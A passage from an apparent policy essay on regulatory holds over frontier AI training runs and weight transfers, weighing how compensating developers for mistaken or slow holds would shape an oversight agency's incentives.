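Even the costs that have been measured are mostly reported by the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's pauses and safety requirements slow its releases, but does not estimate by how much. An authority could require developers to record idle chip-hours, reassigned work and missed delivery dates during every hold. After a few holds, these records would provide at least some evidence about the largest costs.

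### Whether compensation would improve the decisions

Officials do not pay for the chips that sit idle during a hold, but they may take the blame if they let a dangerous run go ahead. This is a reason to expect too many holds. Making the agency compensate innocent companies would give it an incentive to order holds more carefully.

Making the agency pay full compensation from its own budget would probably make it too reluctant to order holds. Under the earlier figures for weight transfers, holds can be worthwhile even if officials stop 500 harmless transfers for each dangerous one. At $10 million each, the agency would owe $5 billion for those 500 holds. Preventing the attack would save its would-be victims $5 billion, but the agency would receive none of it. A budget of $100 million would cover compensation for ten mistaken holds, and after that the agency might ignore warnings it should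 act on.

If the Treasury pays instead of the agency, the agency can afford to act, but the payments no longer discourage it from imposing careless holds. A fund financed by a levy on large developers has the same weakness, although it would spread the loss among the companies that benefit from public trust in the industry. Either arrangement could still make honest companies more willing to cooperate, even if it does not change how officials behave.

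It might be better to make the agency pay only for its own delays. If the examiners had everything they needed by day seven but didn't release the run until day ten, the agency would owe for those three days, up to $14.4 million in the example, or perhaps a fixed fraction of that. The agency could still act on a weak suspicion about a weight transfer, but it would have a good reason to finish the review promptly.

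The payment for a hold should cover only the developer's net loss. A developer that received the full rental value of its chips while also using them for other work would profit from the hold, and one with a failing project might welcome it. Developers would need to report how they used the chips during the hold, and the agency would need someone able to check those reports.
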